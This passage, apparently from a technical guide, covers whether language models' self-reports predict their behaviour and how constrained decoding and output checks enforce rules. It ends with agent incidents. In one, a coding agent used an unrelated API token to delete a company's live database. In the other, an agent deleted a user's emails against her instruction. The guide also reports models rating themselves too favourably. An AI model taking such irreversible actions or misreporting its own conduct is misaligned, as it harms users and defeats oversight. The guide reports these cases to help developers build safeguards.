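| Other models' measured behaviour | None, because nobody asked a question | +0.53 |

Seeing the exact items helped a lot, but asking the model about itself did not. The generic question did at least about as well (+0.28) as the question about the model itself (+0.24), and the difference is small enough to be chance. The models' answers about themselves also fitted other models (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as the model that gave them (0.27).

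The models' answers may still contain a little self-knowledge. Their item-by-item predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with their own behaviour after the analysis removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict. Blandfort and Pawar point out that this correlation could also come from reading the items more carefully.

A model can show self-knowledge only where it differs from other models. On factual knowledge, models mostly found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, compared with up to 97% on the airline evaluations. The weak results on the airline evaluations are therefore better evidence about self-knowledge, although the model also had to forecast a long interaction from its opening.

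The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller ones. The uncertainty was wide enough to allow a modest improvement.

### How good a prediction could be

The measured rates are estimates, which limits how high any correlation can go. Each sycophancy rate, for example, came from at most 20 questions. Suppose a tester measured a model's rates twice and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.64. Even someone who knew the true rates would be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.8 with either set, because

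noise ceiling = √reliability

where reliability is the correlation between the repeated measurements. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this ceiling for each model and evaluation by simulation, and left out cases with a reliability below 0.5. In the typical remaining case, the models' predictions from exact items reached only 27% of the ceiling, so noisy measurement explains little of their poor performance.

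The analysis also left out cases where a model never misbehaved, because there was no variation to predict. GPT-5.5, for example, didn't misuse a tool in any of the tested conditions of one evaluation. If it had said "I would never do that", it would have been right about those conditions. The low correlations therefore mean that a model's answers rarely show where its behaviour is better or worse, though a reassuring answer can still be true.

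### The flattering bias

The models made more favorable predictions when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average, or 9 points lower when they were shown the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher.

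When Blandfort and Pawar compared models' self-reports based on descriptions with what the models did, the predictions averaged 19 points too low, and 42 points too low for misusing tools under pressure. An above-average self-rating is not an error in itself, because the model could be well behaved.

Asking models to compare situations can improve their predictions. When models chose which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour, based only on descriptions, their answers had an average correlation of 0.22 with the measured rates. This may be because a model can identify where it is more likely to fail without having to report a particular failure rate.

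### Questionnaires and advice

Personality questionnaires are an easier way to collect self-reports, but earlier researchers found that models' answers predicted their behaviour poorly. This may have been because psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about language models' habits, such as adding unwanted disclaimers or refusing harmless requests.

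Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and their answers were highly consistent. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also replied to 20 ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of these replies on the same traits.

The correlation between the models' self-ratings and the human ratings averaged 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. It was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but self-rated verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. Neither verbosity correlation could be distinguished from zero. For guardedness, the trait on which the human ratings were most reliable, the correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded.

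Using another model to check self-reports could hide their inaccuracy. Self-ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from a panel of judge models, but at only 0.18 with ratings from people. Contreras treats the difference as suggestive because it rests on a single comparison across 25 models.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tied each self-report to a more specific behaviour. They had 25 models rate their agreement with statements about the advice they give, such as that an upset person should try to see the other side. They then turned each statement into scenarios in which a user had to choose between two actions, only one of which fitted the statement. In one scenario, a sale on a trip to Iceland was about to end and the user hadn't checked their savings.

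Taubenfeld and colleagues limited the comparison with self-reports to scenarios that divided human participants, so that a model couldn't do well just by choosing the obvious answer. Every model rated its impulsiveness below the middle of the scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

That contrast is weaker than it looks, because a rating out of 7 and a share of forced choices are different scales. A model could favour caution in general and still recommend acting quickly in 55% of close cases. The self-ratings also often failed to show which models were more impulsive than others, which is stronger evidence because ranking the models doesn't require the two scales to match.

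### When models predict themselves better than others can

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge comes from tests with short answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a hypothetical prompt, without writing out any reasoning. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u".

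Before special training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common one. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained other models on the same examples. On new kinds of task, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers correctly 36.6% of the time.

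More examples barely helped the outside model, whose accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 of them. The team also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out the answer it would give and then identifies the property from that answer, a process they call self-simulation. This would explain why the models failed with longer outputs. They couldn't beat the simple guess when predicting the length of their own responses or the main character of a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

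### Disputes over privileged access

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, a 2025 paper on models' judgements of sentences, raises the possibility that models may predict themselves better than other models do because of differences between the models. A model might learn patterns in its own behaviour more easily than another model does, without consulting its internal state. Training pairs of models in both directions shows that neither was simply better at the task, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. In the paper's own test, models' statements about sentences reflected their own probabilities no better than they reflected those of similar models. The test covered 21 models, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026).

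Other apparent successes have had simpler explanations. One model could correctly report its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposed checking whether a different model could do the same from the text alone. Aoki and colleagues note that it could, with no loss of accuracy. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that in the tests it examined, a simple classifier that saw only a representation of the input matched the models' self-reports. But it accepts that self-simulation would count as access to something an outsider can't read from the prompt.

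Some models have also described their own behavior accurately without being trained to predict it. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code described their own code as insecure. A strong new habit may be easier to report than the many small tendencies in the nine evaluations.

### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward* with four newer models, and it worked. On single prompts of new kinds, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its own answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But on the behavioural evaluations, the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Learning to predict its next answer evidently didn't help the model predict how often it would behave in a certain way across many situations.

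Their explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that the network computes its answer to a particular prompt while processing that prompt, so training only has to connect this information to the self-report. A rate across many prompts isn't present in any single computation, so the model would have to learn it as a separate fact.

They also tried teaching models such facts directly. Each training example showed a group of questions and asked how many out of 100 similar ones the model would answer "yes" to, with its measured rate as the correct response. The models' predictions improved, but the training also changed how they answered the questions. Scoring a retrained model against its old rates therefore partly tests how well it describes its behavior before the training.

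After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). The paper describes Llama 3.3 70B as having the same problem, but its table shows the reverse, with correlations of 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new.

Training can also make a model more typical, and so easier for anyone to predict. When Gemma-4-31B's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.41, predictions based only on other models' behaviour improved by 0.12, so only the remaining 0.29 could be a gain in self-knowledge. The gains didn't carry over to most of the other evaluations.

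### When stated preferences predict choices

Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies in which models' stated preferences or values did predict their later behaviour in particular settings. Whether a self-report predicts behaviour may depend on how closely the behaviour resembles the question.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices of the same form. However, the paper found a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour when the preferred outcome was used as an incentive.

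*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison, using models' answers to predict the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself. Their accuracy about the effects on a partner or the environment varied by game and model. A developer can't assume that a preference that holds in one task will hold in another.

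### Confidence that an answer followed the rules

A developer can also show a model its finished answer and ask how confident it is that the answer followed the instructions. This should be easier than predicting compliance beforehand, because the model can inspect the text. If low confidence usually meant a broken rule, software could send low-confidence answers to a person to check.

Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, tested four models that are now old and small, with at most 13 billion parameters. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 9 after answering IFEval prompts. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen compliant answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-compliant one, with ties counting as half. The models scored 0.50 to 0.53, and random ratings would score 0.5.

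The ratings partly reflected writing quality. Llama 2 7B gave an average of 7.4 to good answers that broke the rule and 7.0 to weaker ones that followed it. Heo and colleagues therefore made a second test from prepared texts of similar length and high quality. The models' ratings scored 0.64 to 0.71 on obvious violations but only 0.52 to 0.56 on subtle ones, such as including only one of two required keywords.

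Probes of the models' internal activity did better than their stated confidence on the obvious violations, scoring 0.72 to 0.79. The internal activity therefore contained information about compliance that the stated confidence didn't fully reflect. On subtle violations, the probes also scored below 0.60.

The models followed a ban on punctuation in only 10% to 24% of their answers, but for this rule their confidence ratings were relatively good at separating compliant from non-compliant texts. A model may be able to recognise a violation that it can't reliably avoid. Newer models may give better ratings, but a developer should test the ratings before relying on them, particularly for subtle errors.

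The question of whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does also applies to its confidence in its factual answers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a single predictor, trained on several models' past answers, that judged whether the models' answers were correct about as well as classifiers built for each model.

### Testing a self-report

A self-report is still useful as a hypothesis about the model. For the refund rule, the developer could test it as follows:

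1. Ask for a rate in each of several situations, such as a calm customer, an angry one, and one who claims that a manager has approved the refund. Show the model the actual test messages.
2. Ask the same question about capable AI agents in general, and ask a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same messages.
3. Run the test messages many times in new conversations that don't contain the predictions, since a prediction in the context can change the answer.
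4. Compare each set of predictions with the measured rates.

Suppose the model predicts that it will never promise a refund in any of the three situations. The second model predicts rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, and the trials find 0%, 4% and 18%. The first model's predictions were off by 7.3 percentage points on average, and the second model's by 1.3. The first model was right about calm customers, but it didn't predict that it would promise refunds in response to false claims of approval.

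To test a promise, the developer can run step 3 twice, once with the promise in the context and once without it. To test an explanation, the developer can instead remove the supposed cause from the second run.

If a self-report predicts no better than the generic question or the second model, the developer has no reason to give it extra weight. It may still suggest what to test. For example, if the self-report names an angry customer as the person the model would be most likely to give in to, the developer can include angry customers in the trials and check whether the prediction holds. Where trials aren't possible, Blandfort and Pawar recommend using the measured behaviour of a similar model, or asking what AI agents in general would do with the exact items.

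## Enforcing a rule on the text from outside the model

If a model breaks a rule too often in trials, the developer can have software enforce the rule instead. The software can remove forbidden tokens before the decoder picks one, or it can check the finished text and reject it if it breaks the rule. Either way, enforcement no longer depends on the model's scores, but it catches only violations the software can recognise.

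### Removing tokens before the choice

Constrained decoding sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity, a step called masking. Those tokens then have a probability of exactly zero. The permitted tokens keep their proportions:

p′(v) = p(v) / Z

Here v is a permitted token and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens. In the toy customer-service model, masking `escalate_case` raises the probability of `lookup_order` from 63.7% to about 80% and that of `deny_request` from 1.9% to 2.4%. Any other unwanted token therefore needs its own mask.

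The set of permitted tokens changes as the text grows. An opening brace can begin a JSON object, for instance, but it can't follow `{"val`. Early tools checked the whole vocabulary again at every step, which was slow. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, did most of that work in advance:

1. The developer writes the rule as a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns.
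2. Software compiles it into a finite automaton, which is a set of states and a table showing which state each character leads to. Text may end only in certain states, called accepting states.
3. The software tries every token from every state and records which ones fit. This produces an index from states to permitted tokens.
4. At each step of generation, it looks up the current state and masks every token not on the list.
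5. The decoder picks a token, and the automaton moves to the state that the token leads to.

Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the software masks only "A". If the decoder picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" are still allowed. If it picks "1", every token except "A" is still allowed.

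A token can fit the pattern so far and still make the pattern impossible to complete. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) therefore defines the permitted tokens as those that lead to a live state, one from which the text can still reach an accepting state.

A finite automaton can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, because it has a fixed number of states. JSON allows such nesting, so engines that enforce JSON use a grammar and an automaton with a stack, which is a memory that records each open bracket until it closes. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) brought this method to a large commercial service. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and the type of each, and the service compiles the schema into a grammar. On OpenAI's own benchmark of complicated schemas, a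 model trained for the task matched the schema 93% of the time, and masking raised this to 100%.

### What the mask guarantees

The mask guarantees the form of the text but not its truth. Willard and Louf prompted GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, with a question about the year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, the output was a rambling passage about 1895. With a pattern that required a year beginning with 19, the output was "1952". Chomsky was born in 1928, so the constrained answer was still wrong, but it looked like a fact and a database would accept it.

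The guarantee of form also holds only if the output finishes. OpenAI warns that an answer can fail to match the schema if it reaches the length limit or the model refuses the request. The mask can make an unfinished answer more likely, because it blocks some of the ways a model would otherwise stop after going wrong. In a comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, OpenAI's Ted Sanders called such failures "rarer but more catastrophic", since the model can loop, printing technically valid output. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports the same endless repetition, more often with smaller models. Software should therefore check why generation stopped before using the result.

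### How much of a schema the software enforces

A schema can use features that an engine doesn't support. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six engines on nearly 10,000 real schemas. The table shows how many schemas each engine accepted and how many led to a valid output, for schemas with 10 to 30 fields and schemas with 100 to 500. It leaves out Google's Gemini, which supported too few of the larger schemas to report.

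| Engine | Small schemas accepted | Valid output | Large schemas accepted | Valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

The open-source engines all ran a model with only 1 billion parameters, so OpenAI's row isn't directly comparable with theirs. Outlines did badly mainly because it exceeded the 40-second time limit.

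OpenAI's engine rejected most schemas but produced valid output for almost all of those it accepted. Rejection is inconvenient but safe, because the developer sees an error while still building the system. A mask that is too loose lets invalid outputs through without warning. On the official test suite for JSON schemas, XGrammar allowed at least one invalid output in 38 of the 45 categories, and Guidance did so in one. Some engines also blocked valid outputs.

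Guidance performed best overall, but the benchmark's code is published under the Guidance project's name, so an independent test would be useful. The results date from January 2025, and at least one engine, XGrammar, has had a major new version since. Developers can check the finished output with an ordinary schema validator instead of depending on any engine's coverage.

### Speed

Reports differ widely on how masking affects generation speed. In tests by Geng and colleagues on schemas for tool calls, an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 milliseconds per token without a mask, about 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines, and 6 with Guidance. Guidance was faster than no mask because it can insert text without running the model where the schema allows only one continuation.

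*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), which promotes a competing method based on better prompts, found that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain prompt on school arithmetic problems. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim that their own engine causes almost no overall slowdown and compiles more than six times as fast as earlier engines. Speed seems to vary too much between engines to call constrained decoding either slow or free of overhead in general.

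### Whether masking makes the answers worse

Several researchers have found that models reason less accurately when they must answer in JSON. Either the mask or the instruction to use JSON could be responsible. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two effects by running the same prompts with and without a mask. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a clear effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone.

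Most of the newer commercial models lost no accuracy when asked for a format, but enforcing one with a mask could still lower accuracy. GPT-5.4-nano lost little when asked for XML, another data format, but its accuracy on mathematics averaged 59 points lower than in free text when OpenAI's decoder enforced the format.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking can't hurt if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. If the correct answer fits the constraint, its probability under the mask is

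P′(correct) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

with one Z for each token of the answer. No Z is above 1, so P′ is never below P. In the experiments, masks that enforced both the format and the type of answer almost always matched or improved accuracy. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on a school arithmetic test.

That jump mostly reflects the scoring. Without the mask, Gemma rarely produced the exact format, and any other format was counted as wrong, even correct JSON inside a code block. Lee and colleagues searched badly formatted answers for the right result and gave credit for it, which probably explains why they found a small loss where Nguyen and colleagues found a gain. The strict score is the relevant one for a program that can't read a badly formatted answer.

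Nguyen and colleagues also found real corrections when the mask included a fact about the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names. For "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", it correctly listed o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". With a mask that required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa". On this task, enforcing JSON alone left Llama 3 8B's accuracy at 53.6%, and requiring four letters raised it to 71.0%.

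The safest arrangement is to let the model reason in free text and apply the mask only to the final answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. The prompt should still describe the format, because they found that applying a mask without this description led to incoherent text.

### How masking distorts the choice

The proof that masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer doesn't show how much masking raises the probability of wrong ones. Suppose a parcel arrived late, and a model fills in the reason on a refund form that accepts only "Arrived damaged" and "Late delivery". Without masking, the model starts with "Arrived" 90% of the time, then nearly always continues with "late" or "after the weekend", and with "damaged" only 1% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it writes "Late delivery".

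The mask permits both opening words, so the model still starts with "Arrived" 90% of the time. After "Arrived", the mask permits only "damaged". The model therefore writes "Arrived damaged" on the form 90% of the time, compared with 0.9% without the mask.

A developer would normally want to keep the model's relative probabilities for the valid answers. Before masking, "Arrived damaged" had a probability of 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, and "Late delivery" had 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%, for "Arrived damaged" and about 92% for "Late delivery". Masking instead kept "Late delivery" at 10%, consistent with the proof, and gave all the probability it removed to the wrong answer, "Arrived damaged".

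*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a purely mathematical example. A model produces strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar says that a string starting with 0 can contain only zeros. There are 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

Grammar-aligned decoding corrects this by looking ahead. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule:

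p*(v) = p(v) × h(v) / h

Here h(v) is the probability that the model, without the constraint, would finish with a valid text after choosing v, and h is the same probability before the choice. For the refund form, h("Arrived") is 0.01, h("Late") is 1 and h is 0.109, which gives the correct probabilities of 8% for "Arrived" and 92% for "Late".

Calculating h exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so practical methods estimate it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes one called ASAp, which starts with estimates that are too high. Whenever a sample reaches an invalid beginning, ASAp subtracts that beginning's probability, so its estimates improve with each attempt. *AdapTrack* (2025) instead goes back and chooses again, depending on how much probability the mask has removed. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) accepts some distortion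 so that it needs less generation than ASAp.

Generating complete texts without a mask and keeping the first valid one also gives the right proportions. On the refund form this would take about nine attempts on average, and with a stricter grammar it could take thousands. A developer can often avoid the problem by changing the form. Adding "Arrived late" to the list would fix this case, and an "Other" option would at least let the model give a valid answer that isn't false.

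### Blocking words

Masking can also forbid particular words, but tokens don't correspond one-to-one with words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of banning "catatonic" when the model builds it from "cat" and "atonic". Blocking "cat" also prevents every other word that starts with that token. A mask can also miss some forms of a banned word, because the same word may have separate tokens with a capital letter or a space in front.

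Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested both problems in *Don't Say It!*, using an Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using five related words. One method blocked every token that overlapped with the stem of a forbidden word. When a card banned the phrase "per la miseria", the software also treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden and blocked 2,171 tokens. Another method checked each word after the model completed it and went back to replace any forbidden one. The table shows the share of descriptions that followed the rules.

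| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 91.2% | 97.4% |
| Blocked tokens | 98.5% | 92.3% |
| Going back after a forbidden word | 96.4% | 87.1% |

Gemma followed the game's rules in 34.0% of its descriptions when the rules were neither stated nor enforced. Under enforcement, nearly all the remaining failures occurred because the model used the word it was supposed to describe, which the software hadn't blocked. gpt-oss-20b did this so often that enforcement was less successful for it than the instruction.

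Backtracking works better for long lists because the software acts only on a complete match. Paech and colleagues used it to ban up to 8,000 overused words and phrases, and it removed all of them without making the writing worse. Blocking tokens for the same list lowered the writing's quality score to 28 out of 100. But repeated backtracking cut generation speed by 69% to 96%. The method can also discourage a phrase instead of banning it, so the model can still use "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries.

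No list of strings covers every way to express an idea. Paech and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models got around bans by changing the spelling slightly or using related word forms. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" while the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B still conveyed the right verdict 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% without the mask. This ability to convey the same meaning in other words is useful if a company wants to avoid a word, but it makes blocking words a poor way to keep a model off a subject.

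### Checking the text and trying again

If a mask can't express a rule, software can check the finished text and request another attempt when the text breaks the rule. If 5% of answers break the rule and attempts are independent, the probability that three in a row fail is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

Attempts at the same prompt are rarely independent, as Vasileva's repeated trials showed. Suppose the model always fails on 2% of prompts, and these are included in the 5% failure rate. The failure rate on the other 98% is then about 3.1%. Three attempts nearly eliminate those failures, leaving a total of 2% + 98% × 0.031³, or about 2.003%, and even a hundred attempts would not bring it below 2%.

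A retry is more likely to pass if something changes between attempts. The software can report the failed check to the model or use another model. Repeating an identical request at temperature zero rarely helps.

The system also needs a fallback for when every attempt fails, such as a fixed message or a transfer to a person. With a perfect checker and a safe fallback, no violation reaches the user, and the 2% becomes the share of users who get the fallback. This works only if the software holds back the text until the check finishes. Many chat products display words as the model produces them, so the user may have already read a violation by the time a check at the end finds it.

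### Errors in the checker

A JSON parser or a word counter can check format or length with essentially no mistakes. Checking tone or subject matter requires either a judge model or a learned classifier, which is trained on labelled examples and gives each text a score. The developer sets a threshold and rejects texts that score above it. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also rejects more good answers.

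If a share f of drafts break the rule, the classifier misses a share m of those and wrongly rejects a share a of the good drafts, then the share of accepted drafts that break the rule is

f·m / (f·m + (1 − f)(1 − a))

With f = 5%, m = 20% and a = 5%, this comes to 1.1%. The filter removes about four-fifths of the violations, but retries can't reduce the 1.1% if every draft has the same risk.

On difficult prompts, retries can let more bad answers through. In the 2% of prompts where every draft breaks the rule, the classifier misses 20% of the drafts. With a single attempt, 0.4% of all users therefore receive a bad answer, and the rest of the 2% get the fallback. With up to three attempts, if the misses are independent, the chance that a bad draft gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, so nearly 1% of all users receive a bad answer. When breaking a rule would have serious consequences, the system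 should therefore return the fallback after the first rejection.

Adding a second classifier helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first's. If each independently misses 20% of violations, together they miss 4%, but if both miss the same violations, they still miss 20%. Users who want a forbidden answer can also keep rewording their request until one gets through, so a miss rate measured on ordinary conversations may be far lower than the rate for these users.

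### A customer-service assistant with five rules

Suppose a shop's AI assistant must answer in valid JSON, never name a competitor, stay under 80 words, be polite and give no legal advice. Each rule needs a different mechanism. All the rates below are assumed for illustration.

To get valid JSON, the developer uses constrained decoding with a schema of two fields: the reply and a yes-or-no field for "needs a person". The second field lets the model flag that it has no good answer while still following the schema. A parser then checks the result, because the model may refuse or run out of tokens. If 0.5% of drafts fail this way, the parser catches all of them.

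To keep competitor names out of replies, software searches each finished reply for a list of names, ignoring differences in capitals, accents and spacing. Masking would gain little here and could block harmless words. The prompt can include an instruction to discuss only the shop's own products, which avoids putting the competitors' names into the context. If 1% of drafts mention a competitor, and one in 20 of those mentions uses a nickname or misspelling that isn't on the list, the search misses mentions in 0.05% of all drafts.

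To enforce a limit of under 80 words, a program counts the words in each draft and, if there are 80 or more, prompts the model for a shorter version and includes the count. If 6% of drafts are too long, the program catches all of them. Cutting the text at the 79th word would also satisfy the rule, but it could remove the "not" or the deadline that the customer needed. A mask that forced an ending there would have the same problem.

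To enforce a polite tone, a judge model checks each draft only for politeness. Suppose 1% of drafts are impolite, and the judge misses 20% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the polite ones. The impolite drafts it misses are then 0.2% of all drafts.

A rule against giving legal advice is easier to enforce before the model writes anything. A classifier can read each customer's message and send legal questions to a person. If 3% of messages are legal questions and the classifier misses a tenth of them, 0.3% of messages are legal questions that reach the model. If the model gives legal advice in half of those cases, about 0.15% of drafts contain it. An output filter that misses a quarter of these drafts reduces the share to about 0.04%, but it could stay as high as 0.15% if both classifiers fail on the same unusual questions. The output filter might also wrongly reject some good drafts, say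 1% of them.

| Rule | Drafts that break it | Share missed | Violations that pass, per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| No competitor names | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Under 80 words | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Polite tone | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| No legal advice | 0.15% | 25% | 0.04% |

At most 0.29% of first drafts break a rule and still pass every check. The developer allows up to three drafts, but a draft rejected for legal advice goes straight to a person. If no draft passes, the customer gets a fixed message that a person has checked against all five rules.

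The checks reject at most 11.4% of drafts, including 3% for false alarms. If rejections are independent, about 0.15% of customers have all three drafts rejected and get the fixed message or a person instead. The residual failure rate is then about 0.33%, slightly above the 0.29% for a single draft because some messages lead to extra drafts. If rejections are concentrated on certain messages, up to 11.4% of customers could get the fixed message or a person. The residual failure rate would still be at most 0.87%, three times 0.29%, because each customer's message leads to at most three drafts. This limit assumes that later drafts are no worse than first drafts overall.

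Two-thirds of the violations that get through are impolite replies, so a better tone judge would reduce the total more than any other change. The legal rule may still deserve more attention, because one piece of bad legal advice can do more harm than many impolite replies. Its violation rate is also the hardest to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that legal advice appears in no more than 0.04% of delivered replies, people would have to read about 7,500 of them without finding any.

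The developer should measure these rates on the complete system because the behaviour depends on the model, prompt, decoder, schema and validator together (*The Constraint Tax*, 2026). For example, changing the schema could make replies longer, and a new model could be politer but more willing to discuss contracts.

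## Limiting what an agent can do

If a shop's AI assistant sends a rude reply, the shop can usually apologise and send a better one. An agent's output can also be an action, such as deleting a file, making a payment or publishing a document, and a second attempt doesn't undo the first. A rule about actions therefore needs a much lower failure rate than most rules about wording.

Suppose an agent carries out 5,000 tasks a year, and one wrongful deletion would be a disaster. A failure rate of 0.1% per task would be excellent for a rule about style, but here it gives a 99.3% chance of at least one wrongful deletion in the year (1 − 0.999^5000). Keeping that chance below 1% requires a failure rate below about 1 in 500,000. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million independent trials without a failure, more than most developers could run.

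The developer doesn't have to rely on the model alone, because a model can't delete anything by itself. It outputs a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its inputs. A separate program, called the framework, then carries out the call, often by sending a request to another company's service. Both the framework and the service can reject a harmful call whatever the model outputs, whereas an instruction to the model only makes such a call less likely.

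### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. An AI agent deleted its live database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the incident. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a mismatched login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. This required an API token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS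 had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The volume the agent deleted held the live data. The whole thing took nine seconds, and the volume's backups disappeared too.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware, although Techzine had earlier reported that some of it was lost for good.

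When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and added, "I violated every principle I was given". This explanation has the same weakness as any other that a model gives after the fact. One of the rules the agent quoted forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hasn't requested. Read literally, this rule didn't cover the deletion, because git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command. Another quoted rule, against guessing, is broad enough to cover the deletion but too vague for software to check.

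Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, partly confirms Crane's. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to everything in the account, and that the API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Crane is the only source for the token's original purpose, the agent's instructions and the text of the confession. Crane says that every Railway token had full power, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, while admitting that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

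### The OpenClaw inbox

Two months earlier, the agent program OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, without her approval. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reported that Yue wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent to stop it.

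Yue's explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction, as summaries did in the email experiment by Wang and colleagues. The same set-up had worked well for weeks in a small test inbox. If she is right, she could learn little about the real inbox from those weeks, because the test conversations never grew long enough to lose the instruction. She had also deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed something.

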